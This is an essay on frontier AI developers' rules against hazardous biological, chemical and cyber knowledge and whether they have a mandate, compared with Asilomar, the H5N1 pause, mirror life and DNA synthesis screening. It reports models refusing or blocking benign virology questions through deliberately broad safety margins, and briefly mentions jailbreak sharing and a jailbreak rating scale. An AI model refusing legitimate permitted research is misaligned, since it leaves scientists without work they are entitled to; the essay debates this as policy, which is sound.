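# AI Developers' Worldwide Restrictions on Hazardous Knowledge: Private Rules Against Catastrophe and the Question of a Mandate

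## The developers' rules on hazardous knowledge and the question of a mandate

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, restrict what those models will tell people about pathogens, toxic chemicals, nuclear material and breaking into computers. The best known are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. A hazard rule is a restriction that a developer adopts to prevent mass harm, whether it is written in a policy or built into the model or its filters. Hazard rules apply in every country where the developer offers its service, and they rest mainly on the developer's own judgment of risk. Most of the researchers subject to them had no part in writing them. This has led to a dispute over whether a private company needs some kind of authorisation to make rules with that reach, and where it could get one.

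A virologist might ask Claude Fable 5, a model that Anthropic released in June 2026, how an influenza virus enters a cell, copies its genome and gets out. Any virology textbook explains this, but the company's written policy, the model's training or an automated filter could still keep her from getting a full reply. She could also lose her account if the company became suspicious.

### What the written policies forbid

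Anthropic's *Usage Policy* prohibits using the company's products to design, make, acquire or plan the deployment of "biological, chemical, radiological, or nuclear weapons", their precursors or their means of delivery. Even for work that falls short of a weapon, users may not modify, design or test a biological agent to adjust its "lethality, transmissibility, virulence" or its resistance to medical countermeasures. They also may not write malware, or look for or exploit weaknesses in a computer system "without authorization of the system owner". Anthropic exempts security research that the owner has authorised. The clause on biological agents has no matching exemption, so, read literally, it bars a scientist from using the products to weaken a virus for a live vaccine, because doing so adjusts the virus's virulence.

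OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, are much shorter on these matters. They prohibit "weapons development, procurement, or use", including CBRNE (chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive) weapons, and "malicious or abusive cyber activity".

Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) does not mention biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. It forbids "dangerous or illegal activities", such as providing instructions for making illegal or regulated substances, and content that facilitates malware. Google's *Policy guidelines for the Gemini app*, its chatbot, includes "guides for building weapons" among the outputs that Gemini should not produce. Google keeps its more specific precautions outside the user policy. Google DeepMind's *Our approach to bioresilience* (2026) lists four steps for keeping its models safe when experts use them (threat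 modelling, evaluations, mitigations and monitoring) and links them to the company's Frontier Safety Framework.

The virologist's question breaks none of these rules, and wouldn't in any other country. Anthropic's prohibitions "apply to all users and use cases", and Anthropic counts anyone who reaches Claude through a cloud provider, a reseller or another firm's product as a user. None of the three companies writes separate hazard rules for different countries, though local law also applies. A virologist in São Paulo is therefore subject to the same company rules as one in Boston, provided that the developer offers its service in both countries.

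Exceptions depend partly on who the customer is. Google may make them for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic reasons, or where the public benefit is large enough. OpenAI grants them case by case to approved partners. Anthropic offers models with fewer restrictions to users who apply to its verification programmes and pass vetting. It may also negotiate different contract terms with certain governments if it judges the safeguards adequate.

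### From refusal to the closed account

Developers also train the model itself to refuse some requests. According to OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025), its models refuse explicitly harmful requests. On subjects such as virology experiments, immunology and genetic engineering, OpenAI trains them to give high-level explanations but withhold step-by-step instructions and help with failed experiments. The company chose to err on the side of caution for the general public. A question about a viral life cycle should pass this layer easily, but if the virologist then asked why her virus will not grow in the culture dish, she might get a vaguer answer.

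The filter is stricter. It is a safety classifier, a smaller automated model that screens requests and answers and blocks those it classifies as hazardous. Classifiers check every request to Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1, and Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* lists virology among the subjects likely to trigger them. After a block, the conversation usually falls back to a less capable model, Claude Opus 5, which answers instead, and the user is notified. The conversation then stays on Opus unless the user changes it back. Opus has its own filters and may block the question too. Because the classifiers also read attached files, search results and the model's memory of earlier conversations, a paper that the virologist uploaded can trigger a block even if her question alone would not. Programmers who connect to Fable directly get no fallback unless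 they set one up, and Anthropic charges for blocked biology requests even if the model has not yet produced any output, which it says is a defence against coordinated attacks on the filters.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a safety margin of requests that the company deliberately blocks even though they are very likely benign. Anthropic also concedes in its usage policy that a block "does not by itself indicate a violation". A user can therefore follow the policy fully and still get no answer from the model she chose, and Anthropic can change what it blocks without changing the policy.

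OpenAI's filters block the response and trigger an automated review, followed by human review where necessary. In *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a post on OpenAI's user forum, a researcher described how Codex, the company's coding agent, stopped partway through a research task with a notice that eligible researchers could apply for "Trusted Access". The researcher asked for whatever part of the answer was permissible and got the same notice. OpenAI advises people in this position to narrow the request and leave out procedural details that safety or analysis does not require, but laboratory researchers are often asking specifically for the procedure.

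Developers may also act against a user's account. Anthropic may warn a user it suspects of a violation, slow the service down, or suspend or end access. OpenAI may suspend the account and investigate the person behind it, and in egregious cases it may notify the police. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, the company can also cut off an individual customer of a firm that builds products on its models over suspicious biological or chemical activity, and it cannot currently lift such a block for one person. Google warns on the help page for its *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* that repeated violations may lead it to restrict the user's Google account as well as the AI products.

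All three companies accept appeals, and each handles the appeals against its own penalties. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* explains that its Safeguards team, which enforces the policy, also reviews bans. Outsiders can't easily tell how often a harmless question leads to a ban. A user who posted *My Account got deactivated for asking a biology question* on OpenAI's forum reported losing both the account and the appeal, but the story rests on that person's word.

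### Dual use, uplift and mass casualties

The developers' case for blocking questions they believe to be harmless starts with dual-use research, which is legitimate research whose results or methods could also be used to cause harm. Anthropic gives two examples. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to prevent. The scientists who developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, began by isolating the components of snake venom that make a victim's blood pressure crash. In both cases, the useful step is also the dangerous one. A filter cannot determine from a request for help with that step what the person intends to do afterwards, and a capable attacker will try to sound like a legitimate researcher.

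If dual use were enough to justify restricting knowledge, it would justify restricting libraries too. The developers' case therefore also depends on uplift, the ability to cause harm that a user gains from the AI beyond what other sources would provide. Anthropic's model announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), gives internet search engines as the obvious comparison. By that standard, answering the virologist's opening question provides almost no uplift. Patient help with a failing experiment might provide a good deal, since she can't show a textbook her results and get suggestions about what went wrong.

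Anthropic has tried to measure uplift directly. *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes trials in which participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and the other also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Biodefence experts graded the plans, and the participants with Claude 4 models scored much higher and made substantially fewer critical errors. A similar experiment in 2023 had found no significant difference, so the gap seems to have opened as the models improved.

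Turning a written plan into a weapon still takes much more work. Anthropic ran a small laboratory pilot in 2024 and saw no uplift from Claude, though the participants without Claude also did surprisingly well. The company took this as a hint that hands-on skill may be a lower barrier than many people suppose. The pilot had only eight participants and used fairly basic protocols, so it can hardly settle the matter either way. By August 2026 Anthropic had taken a firmer position, reporting that its own assessments showed Fable 5 could give a malicious actor significant uplift.

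AI can also help people commit fraud and spread disinformation, but developers do not block whole subjects to prevent this. A single failure in biology could do more harm, because a virus can spread far beyond its first target. Cheaper DNA synthesis and standard laboratory kits have also weakened the material obstacles that used to protect everyone. Anthropic describes the danger as a low-probability, high-impact scenario and acknowledges that its own staff disagree about its size. With fraud, a company can watch what happens and tighten its rules afterwards. OpenAI rejects that approach for biology, saying it is not acceptable to wait for an attack before deciding how much protection is enough. Developers apply some of this reasoning to large-scale cyberattacks, where the attackers are more numerous and often want money.

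Anthropic has treated the two kinds of error very differently. For years it banned all use of Claude for lobbying and election campaigns. It narrowed the ban after users complained that it got in the way of policy research and civic education, according to its *Usage policy update* (2025). Less than a year later, it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, knowing that this would frustrate legitimate users, because it thought misuse could be catastrophic.

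### Legitimacy, mandate and the dispute

Even if the developers are roughly right about the risk, that does not entitle them to decide what is done about it. Someone who padlocks a neighbour's gate because the pool behind it is unfenced may be right about the danger to children and still have no right to be on the neighbour's land. Legitimacy is the moral right to make and enforce rules for others, and is separate from whether the rules are wise. A mandate is authorisation to make such rules, given by the people who will live under them or by an institution entitled to act for those people.

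Several things might give a developer a mandate, or stand in for one. Users might confer it when they accept the terms of service. A legislature might pass a law that requires or permits the restriction. A state might delegate the task to a company, as some states leave technical inspections to private bodies. Expertise might count, if those who understand a danger best have a claim to set the rules about it. In an emergency, necessity might be enough, if the harm is so grave and imminent that someone has to act before anyone can authorise them.

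The developers' current rules are partly required by law and partly voluntary. Anthropic (2026) maintains its Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with SB 53 (a California law on frontier AI) and other regulations. It also maintains its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary statement of what it thinks best practice should be, including where that differs from what the law requires.

Those who see no need for a mandate argue that businesses are ordinarily free to refuse customers. A chemical supplier, for example, may turn away a customer it has doubts about without needing a mandate. The virologist whose question Fable 5 refuses still has her textbooks, her colleagues and her laboratory, and she can put the question to Opus. Answering everything would also expose people in every country to a greater risk of an engineered epidemic, and no developer has asked them whether they accept it.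 Some specialists think the companies refuse too little. In Ynet's *AI chatbots showed scientists how to make biological weapons, NYT reports*, the biologist Kevin Esvelt argues that they should withhold more of biology than they do now and open it only to people they have vetted.

The other side doubts that the supplier is a fair comparison. There are many chemical suppliers, but only a few companies train models of this class, and their rules tend to be similar. Anthropic found in 2025 that every safety framework published by a frontier developer addressed biological risk in some form. A researcher refused at one company may well be refused at the next. If AI is becoming a standard instrument of science, a handful of firms are deciding for the whole world which research may use it. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* refers to "a real cost to legitimate research", and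 *Same vaccine question, three AI models, different answers*, by a Nigerian vaccine researcher, asks what happens when safeguards against biological harm obstruct the prevention of disease.

Critics also note that much of the process stays inside one company. Helen King, a vice president at Google DeepMind, told Axios in *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* (2026) that the company would not launch a model that had reached a critical level of capability without appropriate mitigations. She said no model had reached it yet, citing Google's own evaluations. Even if the commitment is sincere, Google defines the level, runs the tests and interprets the results. In Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026), the researcher Jassi Pannu also notes that no expert-backed guidance exists on which biological data poses a meaningful risk, so some developers "make their best guess" and leave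 viral data out of a model's training.

The point about people who never agreed to the risk can also be used to argue for taking the choice away from companies altogether, since a permissive model and a restrictive one both impose something on people who had no say. The defenders' answer is mostly about time, because somebody has to decide what the filter blocks by the day a model goes on sale. Anthropic estimated that holding Fable 5 back until its filters were much more precise would have taken weeks or months, and a public body starting from nothing would probably have needed longer.

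## Scientists who limited their own research: recombinant DNA, H5N1 influenza and mirror life

Molecular biologists had a similar problem in the 1970s, when new experiments were becoming possible faster than anyone could judge their danger. They stopped some of their own work until they had agreed on rules. Influenza researchers did much the same with H5N1 in 2012, and in 2024 a group of biologists asked their own field to give up the goal of creating mirror life, which nobody had yet done.

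### The moratorium of 1974 and the Asilomar meeting

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. By 1973 they could cut DNA at chosen points, splice in a gene from another species and grow the result in the bacterium *E. coli*. Some strains of *E. coli* live in the human gut, so a gene for antibiotic resistance, or one from a tumour virus, might conceivably escape from a laboratory and spread. Researchers at a conference that summer voted to ask the US National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazard. The Academy turned to Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist. According to Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, Berg had already postponed one of his own experiments after a younger colleague telephoned to object.

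In July 1974, Berg, Baltimore and nine other scientists published a letter in *Science*, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asking scientists everywhere to join them in putting off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new combinations of antibiotic resistance, or genes for toxins that they did not already carry. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself independently. The signatories admitted that the risk was "potential rather than demonstrated" and that the delay would cost some worthwhile research. They also called for an international meeting and asked the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, to consider setting up a committee to write guidelines. They could not enforce any of this. Many scientists protested, but everyone observed the moratorium, according to the National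 Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

The meeting took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. About 150 people came, some 90 of them American. Berg took suggestions but made the final decision on whom to invite. Fredrickson, who became director of NIH later that year, calls the guests molecular biology's elite, and his list of participants includes nobody from Africa or Latin America. Philippe Kourilsky, one of the French scientists, later regretted that no ecologists were there. Sixteen journalists attended after promising to file no stories until the meeting ended. Science for the People, a group of politically active scientists, sent an open letter demanding that the moratorium continue until the public had a part in the decision, but the conference never formally discussed the letter.

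The organisers wrote a draft statement during the last night and gave the participants one morning to agree on it. A large majority voted to resume work with safeguards, after a voluntary halt of seven months. When Berg called the final vote, Stanley Cohen protested that he could not support a text without seeing its wording. Four or five people voted against, including Cohen and James Watson, who had both signed the 1974 letter.

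In the *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, the organisers matched the precautions to the estimated risk of each kind of experiment. They set four levels of containment:

- For minimal risk, ordinary clinical laboratory practice was enough, with coats and no eating or smoking.
- For low risk, they added restricted access, a ban on sucking liquids into pipettes by mouth, and safety cabinets for work that could release droplets.
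- For moderate risk, they required gloves, laboratories kept at lower air pressure than their surroundings, and weakened organisms that would struggle to multiply outside.
- For high risk, they required air locks, showers on leaving, treatment of all air and waste, and organisms that researchers had rigorously tested for their inability to survive elsewhere.

Some experiments, including any that cloned DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, had to wait no matter which laboratory would do them. The organisers expected to start with strict rules and relax them as they learned more. They asked scientists to use the statement as a guide until national bodies had drawn up their own codes.

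### The NIH guidelines

The new NIH committee met on 28 February 1975, the day after the Asilomar conference ended, and adopted the conference's provisional statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories in the United States. The rules now covered American researchers who had not been invited to Asilomar and had not voted on the statement.

The committee then spent most of the year on a permanent version of the guidelines. When it had finished, Fredrickson insisted on a public hearing, to the dismay of the committee's chairman. Fredrickson explains in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that he saw no other way to lower the tension or to defend the rules afterwards. He also admits that by the spring of 1976 the voluntary agreements "were losing their hold on the scientists". NIH issued the guidelines on 23 June 1976. They did not have the force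 of regulations, and although other federal agencies agreed to apply them, they did not cover private companies.

The biochemist Erwin Chargaff thought NIH was the wrong regulator because it funded most of the research it would oversee. But Watson, Cohen and David Baltimore had asked NIH for guidelines to give laboratories across the country one predictable standard, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*. Members of Congress introduced twelve bills on the subject in 1977 and 1978, but scientists lobbied hard against them and none became law. Opponents of the research also sued NIH twice. In one case, a federal court considered whether the agency had properly examined the consequences and ruled for the government.

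Fredrickson estimated that the rules needed revising within six months, but the revision did not take effect until January 1979. It exempted many experiments that scientists now considered harmless, lowered the precautions for others and added more non-scientists to the committee. Fredrickson attributed the delay to hearings, a long departmental review and the first version's lack of any procedure for changing it. He thought that version had needed changing partly because the molecular biologists had not involved enough specialists in infectious disease in writing it. Those specialists had a better idea of how unlikely the usual laboratory strain, *E. coli* K-12, was to cause an epidemic. About 80 per cent of studies used that strain. According to the Congressional Research Service (1982), in 1980 NIH stopped requiring many of the researchers who worked with it to report the details of their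 experiments, and in 1981 its committee voted for a further exemption.

None of the hazards debated at Asilomar had appeared by 1991, when Fredrickson wrote his second history. He argued that this should not count against the scientists, who could only act on what they knew in 1975. That seems a fair defense of the decision to pause, but it is a weaker defense of the thirty months in which the guidelines stayed practically unchanged despite changing evidence.

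### A city claims a say

On the day NIH issued its guidelines, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a public hearing about a containment laboratory that Harvard wanted to build. In the recording that MIT published as *Hypothetical Risk* (1976), the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, who disliked the university, tells Harvard's delegation to stop using abbreviations because most people in the room, himself included, are laypeople. Two weeks later the council voted 5 to 4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on experiments that needed the two highest levels of containment, as Science for the People's *Current Opinion* reported at the time. The council later extended the moratorium by another three months.

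The council also asked for a citizens' review board. James Sullivan, the Cambridge city manager in 1976, explained in a letter how he had chosen its members. He rejected a panel of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens because the two camps would spend their time trying to win over the neutral members. He also rejected a panel of scientists because, he wrote, scientists were divided about the danger and it would be hard to find any without a settled view. He also mentioned the problem of letting people with an interest in the experiments control them. He appointed residents instead, including a nurse, a structural engineer and a former mayor, with the city's health commissioner as chair. Two members were doctors. The board could hire scientific consultants and request reports from the safety committees at Harvard and MIT.

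Its members heard 75 hours of testimony. In January 1977 they concluded unanimously that the research could go ahead under rules slightly stricter than NIH's, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*. Dalton's *City Council Approves DNA Research*, in the same newspaper, reported that the council made almost all of their recommendations law in February, after voting down Vellucci's proposal for a complete ban. The law was the first in the country to regulate recombinant DNA.

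The Cambridge board is useful evidence on whether laypeople can make rules about a technical hazard. It reached its verdict about five months after it was appointed, and it neither banned the research nor simply accepted what the universities said. It also closed a gap left by NIH. David Clem, then a councillor, told GBH News' *Fifty years later Cambridge hearings on gene editing inspire theater production* (2026) that privately funded laboratories in the city had to meet the same standards as those with NIH money. Phillip Sharp, a Nobel laureate who co-founded the drug company Biogen, said the certainty this provided made Cambridge the right place for the firm. Both men profited from the biotechnology boom, Clem as a property developer, so they have reason to remember the process fondly. But Jonathan King, an MIT biologist who testified about the dangers and wanted stronger rules, also considers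 the result a step forward for public health.

### The bird flu papers of 2011

H5N1 is a bird flu virus that rarely infects people but has killed about 60 per cent of those known to have caught it. In 2011 Ron Fouchier, at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka, at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, each submitted a paper reporting that modified forms of the virus could spread through the air between ferrets, the usual laboratory stand-in for humans. Until then nobody knew whether H5N1 could adapt to spread this way among mammals. The finding was important for pandemic preparation, and possibly also useful to someone who wanted to cause a pandemic.

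The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a committee of outside experts, to review the papers. In December 2011 the board unanimously recommended that the journals publish the conclusions without the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the work. The recommendation was not binding. In an article reprinted in the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013), the board's members compared the situation to Asilomar. However, Berg's group had stopped before doing the experiments it was worried about, whereas the H5N1 researchers had already finished their NIH-funded work.

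On 20 January 2012, 39 influenza researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a 60-day pause. In *Pause on avian flu transmission research* (2012), Fouchier, García-Sastre and colleagues agreed to stop work that could make H5N1 more transmissible in mammals, as well as experiments with the viruses that already spread between ferrets. US agencies that funded or carried out such research said they would also observe the pause. According to the medical news site MDedge, the signatories worked in the United States, the Netherlands, Britain, Japan, China, Canada, Germany and Italy. Apart from China, the list left out the countries with the most experience of the disease, such as Indonesia and Vietnam.

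Indonesia stopped sending H5N1 samples to the World Health Organization (WHO) in late 2006, reportedly after an Australian company developed a vaccine from an Indonesian strain. Its officials set out their reasons in *Towards mutual trust, transparency and equity in virus sharing mechanism* (2008). One was that laboratories had passed samples on without the supplying country's permission, which WHO's own guidance required, as CIDRAP's *Indonesia details reasons for withholding H5N1 viruses* (2008) reported. After long negotiations, WHO's member states adopted a framework in 2011 under which countries share their viruses and receive a share of the benefits. Laboratories that get samples through WHO's network must also involve scientists from the country of origin.

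WHO warned ten days after the NSABB's announcement that the new research must not undermine this agreement. The warning was understandable, since the affected countries had just been persuaded to hand over their viruses, and an American committee was now proposing to decide which findings their scientists could read.

In February 2012 WHO invited 22 people to Geneva, including representatives of countries where the virus was circulating. The group rejected the plan to publish shortened papers and give the missing details only to approved scientists. They said nobody had a workable way to choose those scientists across many countries and keep the details secret, and that a knowledgeable reader could probably work out what was missing. They preferred full publication after a delay. The NSABB's chairman, Paul Keim, and Anthony Fauci, head of the NIH institute for infectious diseases, did not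 support this preference, according to CIDRAP's *WHO H5N1 study group extends moratorium, calls for full publication*. The group also extended the pause without saying when it would end. Fidler, a professor of law, complained in *The WHO Meeting on Controversial H5N1 Research* that nobody knew who would take part in the next stage or how it would reach decisions. He also pointed out that the US government had no means of stopping full publication.

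The NSABB reversed its position at the end of March, after considering revised papers and a classified briefing in a closed meeting. It voted unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's paper in full and 12 to 6 to recommend publishing Fouchier's. The majority thought the revised papers would not allow anyone to misuse the research in the near term, and worried that other countries would see the United States as withholding information useful to public health. Both papers appeared in the following months, Fouchier's after the Dutch government granted an export licence.

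The 60-day pause lasted a year. Fouchier, García-Sastre and Kawaoka (2012), in *The pause on avian H5N1 influenza virus transmission research should be ended*, noted that governments had by then reached different conclusions about safety. A Dutch commission accepted an enhanced version of the second-highest level of containment, while Canada's public health agency required the highest for viruses able to spread efficiently between people. In January 2013 the researchers who had imposed the pause on themselves declared it over, saying its aims had been met "in some countries" and nearly met in others, as quoted in CIDRAP's *Research moratorium on modified H5N1 viruses ends*. They decided that others had had enough time to respond, although the US government had not yet finished its new framework for assessing such work.

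### Mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms that mirror each other like left and right hands. Life on Earth builds its proteins from left-handed components and its DNA from right-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would have both reversed. Nobody has made one, but chemists can already make mirror versions of some proteins, which interest drug developers because the body breaks them down slowly.

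In December 2024 Kate Adamala, a biologist at the University of Minnesota, and 37 colleagues published a warning in *Science*, *Confronting risks of mirror life*. Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shape of their molecules, and so do the viruses that keep bacterial populations down. A bacterium built from mirror-image molecules might escape both, and could then infect people, animals and plants with little to stop it. The group thought that making one was at least a decade away. It recommended that nobody try unless strong new evidence showed that the danger was not real, and that funders refuse to pay for attempts. Some of the group, including Adamala, had been working towards mirror cells and gave up that goal.

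Scientists discussed the proposal at meetings in 2025, including one at Asilomar for the fiftieth anniversary of the original conference and others in Paris and Manchester. They widely agreed that nobody should build a mirror organism, but disagreed more about how early to stop. A mirror version of the ribosome, the part of a cell that assembles proteins, would make mirror drugs much easier to produce but would also remove one of the main obstacles to a mirror cell. Ting Zhu, whose laboratory in China makes mirror-image enzymes, has defended research on the molecules as separate from any attempt to create life. A UNESCO bioethics committee recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium on mirror cells, but UNESCO cannot impose one. At the start of 2026, the proposed limit was a recommendation that depended on researchers' restraint and funders' willingness to turn down applications.

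Of the three interventions, this one came at the earliest stage of research and probably required the least sacrifice, since few laboratories were close enough to the goal to lose much by giving it up. By contrast, a developer that blocks questions about virology interrupts work people are already doing.

### Binding oneself and binding customers

Berg, Fouchier, Kawaoka and Adamala all limited their own work. They lost time by doing so, which made their sincerity easier to believe and gave them a reason not to keep the limits longer than necessary. When Claude Fable 5 refuses to answer a virologist's question, Anthropic has made that decision for her. The company loses some sales and goodwill, but much of the loss falls on the virologist because the experiment is hers.

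The developers have a good answer to part of this. Self-restraint works against accidents because the people who might cause them are the ones holding back, but it does not stop an attacker. George Church, a Harvard geneticist who took part in the early research, told The Harvard Crimson that the Cambridge debate had almost entirely ignored deliberate misuse. A developer is worried about what strangers will do with its model, so unless it withholds the model from everyone, its hazard rules have to bind customers too. That need explains the form of developers' rules, but it also makes the question of a mandate harder to avoid than it was for Berg.

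The scientists also argued mostly in the open. Reporters watched Asilomar, and NIH later published more than 4,000 pages of hearings, letters and other records, which it placed in about 600 public libraries. The H5N1 dispute was more secretive because explaining exactly what is dangerous can help the wrong person, a concern AI developers share. Even so, the NSABB published its reasoning and its vote, in which six members dissented. When an AI developer decides what its classifiers will block, outsiders rarely learn whether anyone there objected.

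The most important difference between the recombinant DNA and influenza pauses may be what followed them. Berg's group asked for a public committee in the same letter that announced the moratorium, and less than two years later NIH issued guidelines after a public hearing. The influenza researchers did worse because they resumed their work before the US framework was ready. A developer could follow Berg's example by presenting its rules as temporary and naming the public body it wants to take them over.

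Defenders of the companies can reply that Asilomar was also the work of a small, self-selected group. One man settled the guest list, a handful of organisers wrote the statement overnight, and the participants did not discuss the only organised demand for public participation. Fredrickson describes the scientists uniting on the last evening, after a panel of lawyers had warned them that government would want a say. Baltimore had told them on the first day that if they could not agree, there was nobody else to turn to. An AI company about to release a model could say the same. People who admire Asilomar despite this can hardly object to a developer's rules only because a few experts wrote them.

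The reply justifies acting first, but it is a weaker argument for staying in charge, because Asilomar's membership was too narrow and others spent years correcting that. Infectious disease specialists changed the science behind the rules, non-scientists joined the NIH committee, and Cambridge wrote its own law. They could do this because the scientists had given up control of the rules within a day of agreeing on them.

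## Rules agreed within an industry: DNA synthesis screening and the Frontier Model Forum

Companies that make DNA to order resemble AI developers more closely than the Asilomar scientists did, because the people they restrict are their customers. A researcher sends a company a genetic sequence, and the company makes the DNA and ships it, usually in about a week for a gene-length piece. Someone could try to order the genes of a dangerous virus the same way. In 2009, five of these companies agreed on how to prevent this, a year before the US government issued any guidance on it.

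### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

The five companies formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC) and adopted a common screening protocol. According to ATUM's *World's Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol*, members under the protocol compare the complete sequence of every gene order with the consortium's database of regulated pathogens and with at least one international sequence collection. They also review the customer and the customer's organisation.

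When an order matches a sequence from a regulated pathogen, members may still fill it for government, university and industrial laboratories, according to SynBioBeta, a synthetic biology news site. They must first verify the laboratory, which must be demonstrably doing legitimate research. They may not sell to resellers.

The founders made 80 per cent of all synthesised genes, according to the trade publication GEN, and a later estimate gave the whole consortium about the same share of DNA synthesis. The consortium had 23 members by 2022. However, EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022), from a US research consortium for engineering biology, notes that a company has to demonstrate its screening only once, when it joins. The uncovered fifth of the market is also more important than its size suggests, because customers can go there after a member refuses them. A careful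 attacker could even split an order among several members, so that none of them sees enough of the sequence to recognise it.

Governments later issued guidance. In 2010 the US Department of Health and Human Services recommended that providers check both customers and sequences, as EBRC's *Strengthening a Safe and Secure Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Ecosystem* (2025) recounts. Britain published voluntary guidance in 2024. The United States adopted a new framework that year and tied it to federal research funding, so it did not cover buyers without such funding. *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*, from the Washington think tank AEI, explains that an executive order of May 2025 directed the White House science office to add enforcement to the framework and to plan for screening outside federally funded research.

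A general legal duty to screen was still only a proposal in the United States in 2026. In January, Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill that would direct the Secretary of Commerce to make gene synthesis companies screen their orders and customers (Bergeson and Hutton, *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*, 2026). Companies would also face audits and fines of up to $750,000. PolicyRisk's bill tracker lists the bill as introduced, the first stage (*Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, 2026). Tom Inglesby, director of the Center for Health Security at Johns Hopkins University, welcomed the bill partly because many leading American firms already meet its standards (Center for Health Security, *CHS commends senators' new bill to create federal biotech security framework*, 2026).

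This is encouraging for anyone who hopes private rules can prepare the way for public ones. By the time legislators considered a mandate, companies had shown that screening was practical, and Congress could copy much of what they did. But seventeen years after the companies adopted their protocol, Congress still had not made screening compulsory, and firms outside the consortium could meanwhile largely ignore the problem.

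### What the Frontier Model Forum coordinates

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, a trade body for AI developers, in July 2023 (The Star, *Tech giants form AI group focused on ensuring safety*, 2023). Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, and these six were still the only members when the forum's executive director, Chris Meserole, testified to Congress in June 2026. An article in Just Security notes that neither SpaceXAI nor any startup is a member.

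The members fund and oversee the Forum. Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* describes a non-profit that does not lobby and has an operating board of company representatives. Its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists one board member from each company, most of them senior policy staff. None of them represents a government or the scientists who use the models. To join, a company must show that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale, has a record of safety work and intends to contribute. The Forum is also small for its subject, with operating revenue of $3 million in its 2025 financial year.

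In March 2025 all the members signed an agreement to share information with one another about threats to public safety. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* sets out what it covers:

- flaws in models and their safeguards, including jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting past the safeguards;
- threats, such as people trying to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it;
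- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks.

Sharing is voluntary. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*, members had exchanged collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols by February 2026. The Forum also planned to try sharing with frontier companies outside its membership.

The Forum also works on how to measure danger. In December 2024 it published a classification of biological safety tests. In May 2025 it published a paper on what it called an emerging industry consensus about a biosafety threshold, the level of ability at which a model may need further assessment or stronger safeguards. The Forum now manages a research fund, supported by its founding members, that helped pay for the Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 questions about practical problems in virus research. Another paper sorted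 the results of biological safety tests into those that companies should publish, show only to trusted experts, or keep private.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) covers thresholds and ways of modelling an attack. In November 2026 the Forum released a common scale for rating jailbreaks that unlock hacking abilities. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, likened it to CVSS, the scoring system that security teams use for software flaws. Assessors score how much ability a jailbreak unlocks, how broad that ability is, and how easily someone could discover and use the jailbreak. In *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*, the Forum invites outsiders to comment until 21 December.

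None of this specifies which of a virologist's questions a member should block. Each company writes its own safety framework, decides how strict its filters are, chooses which customers get exceptions and hears appeals against its own bans. The results differ, as the Nigerian vaccine researcher found when three models gave different answers to one question. Anthropic also made its own decision to launch Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology blocked.

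That division may not last. The Forum's February update also mentions using the sharing agreement to develop "emerging practice documents for model outputs" and test datasets for dual-use prompts. These go beyond warnings about attackers to what a model should say to someone whose intentions are unclear. If six companies adjust their filters using the same examples, they will tend to refuse the same questions, even without agreeing to do so.

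### Why competitors would agree to be careful

A gene synthesis company that turns away a suspicious order loses the sale. If its competitors don't screen, the customer buys from one of them, and the careful company has paid for screening without protecting anyone. Once most of the market screens to the same standard, a company has much less to lose by refusing an order. AI developers face a similar problem, and an article in Lawfare argues that competition already encourages them to cut corners on safety. A shared rule would let a developer tighten its filters without worrying about losing customers to a more permissive member of the agreement.

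Cooperation can also make a ban harder to evade. Somebody who loses an OpenAI account for trying to design a pathogen can apply for a Claude account, and Anthropic may have no reason to be suspicious. The Forum lists "potential threat actors" as an example of what members may share information about, which could mean anything from a state hacking group to a named customer. A commenter in the online discussion *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* noted that the full agreement is not public, so outsiders can't check which is meant.

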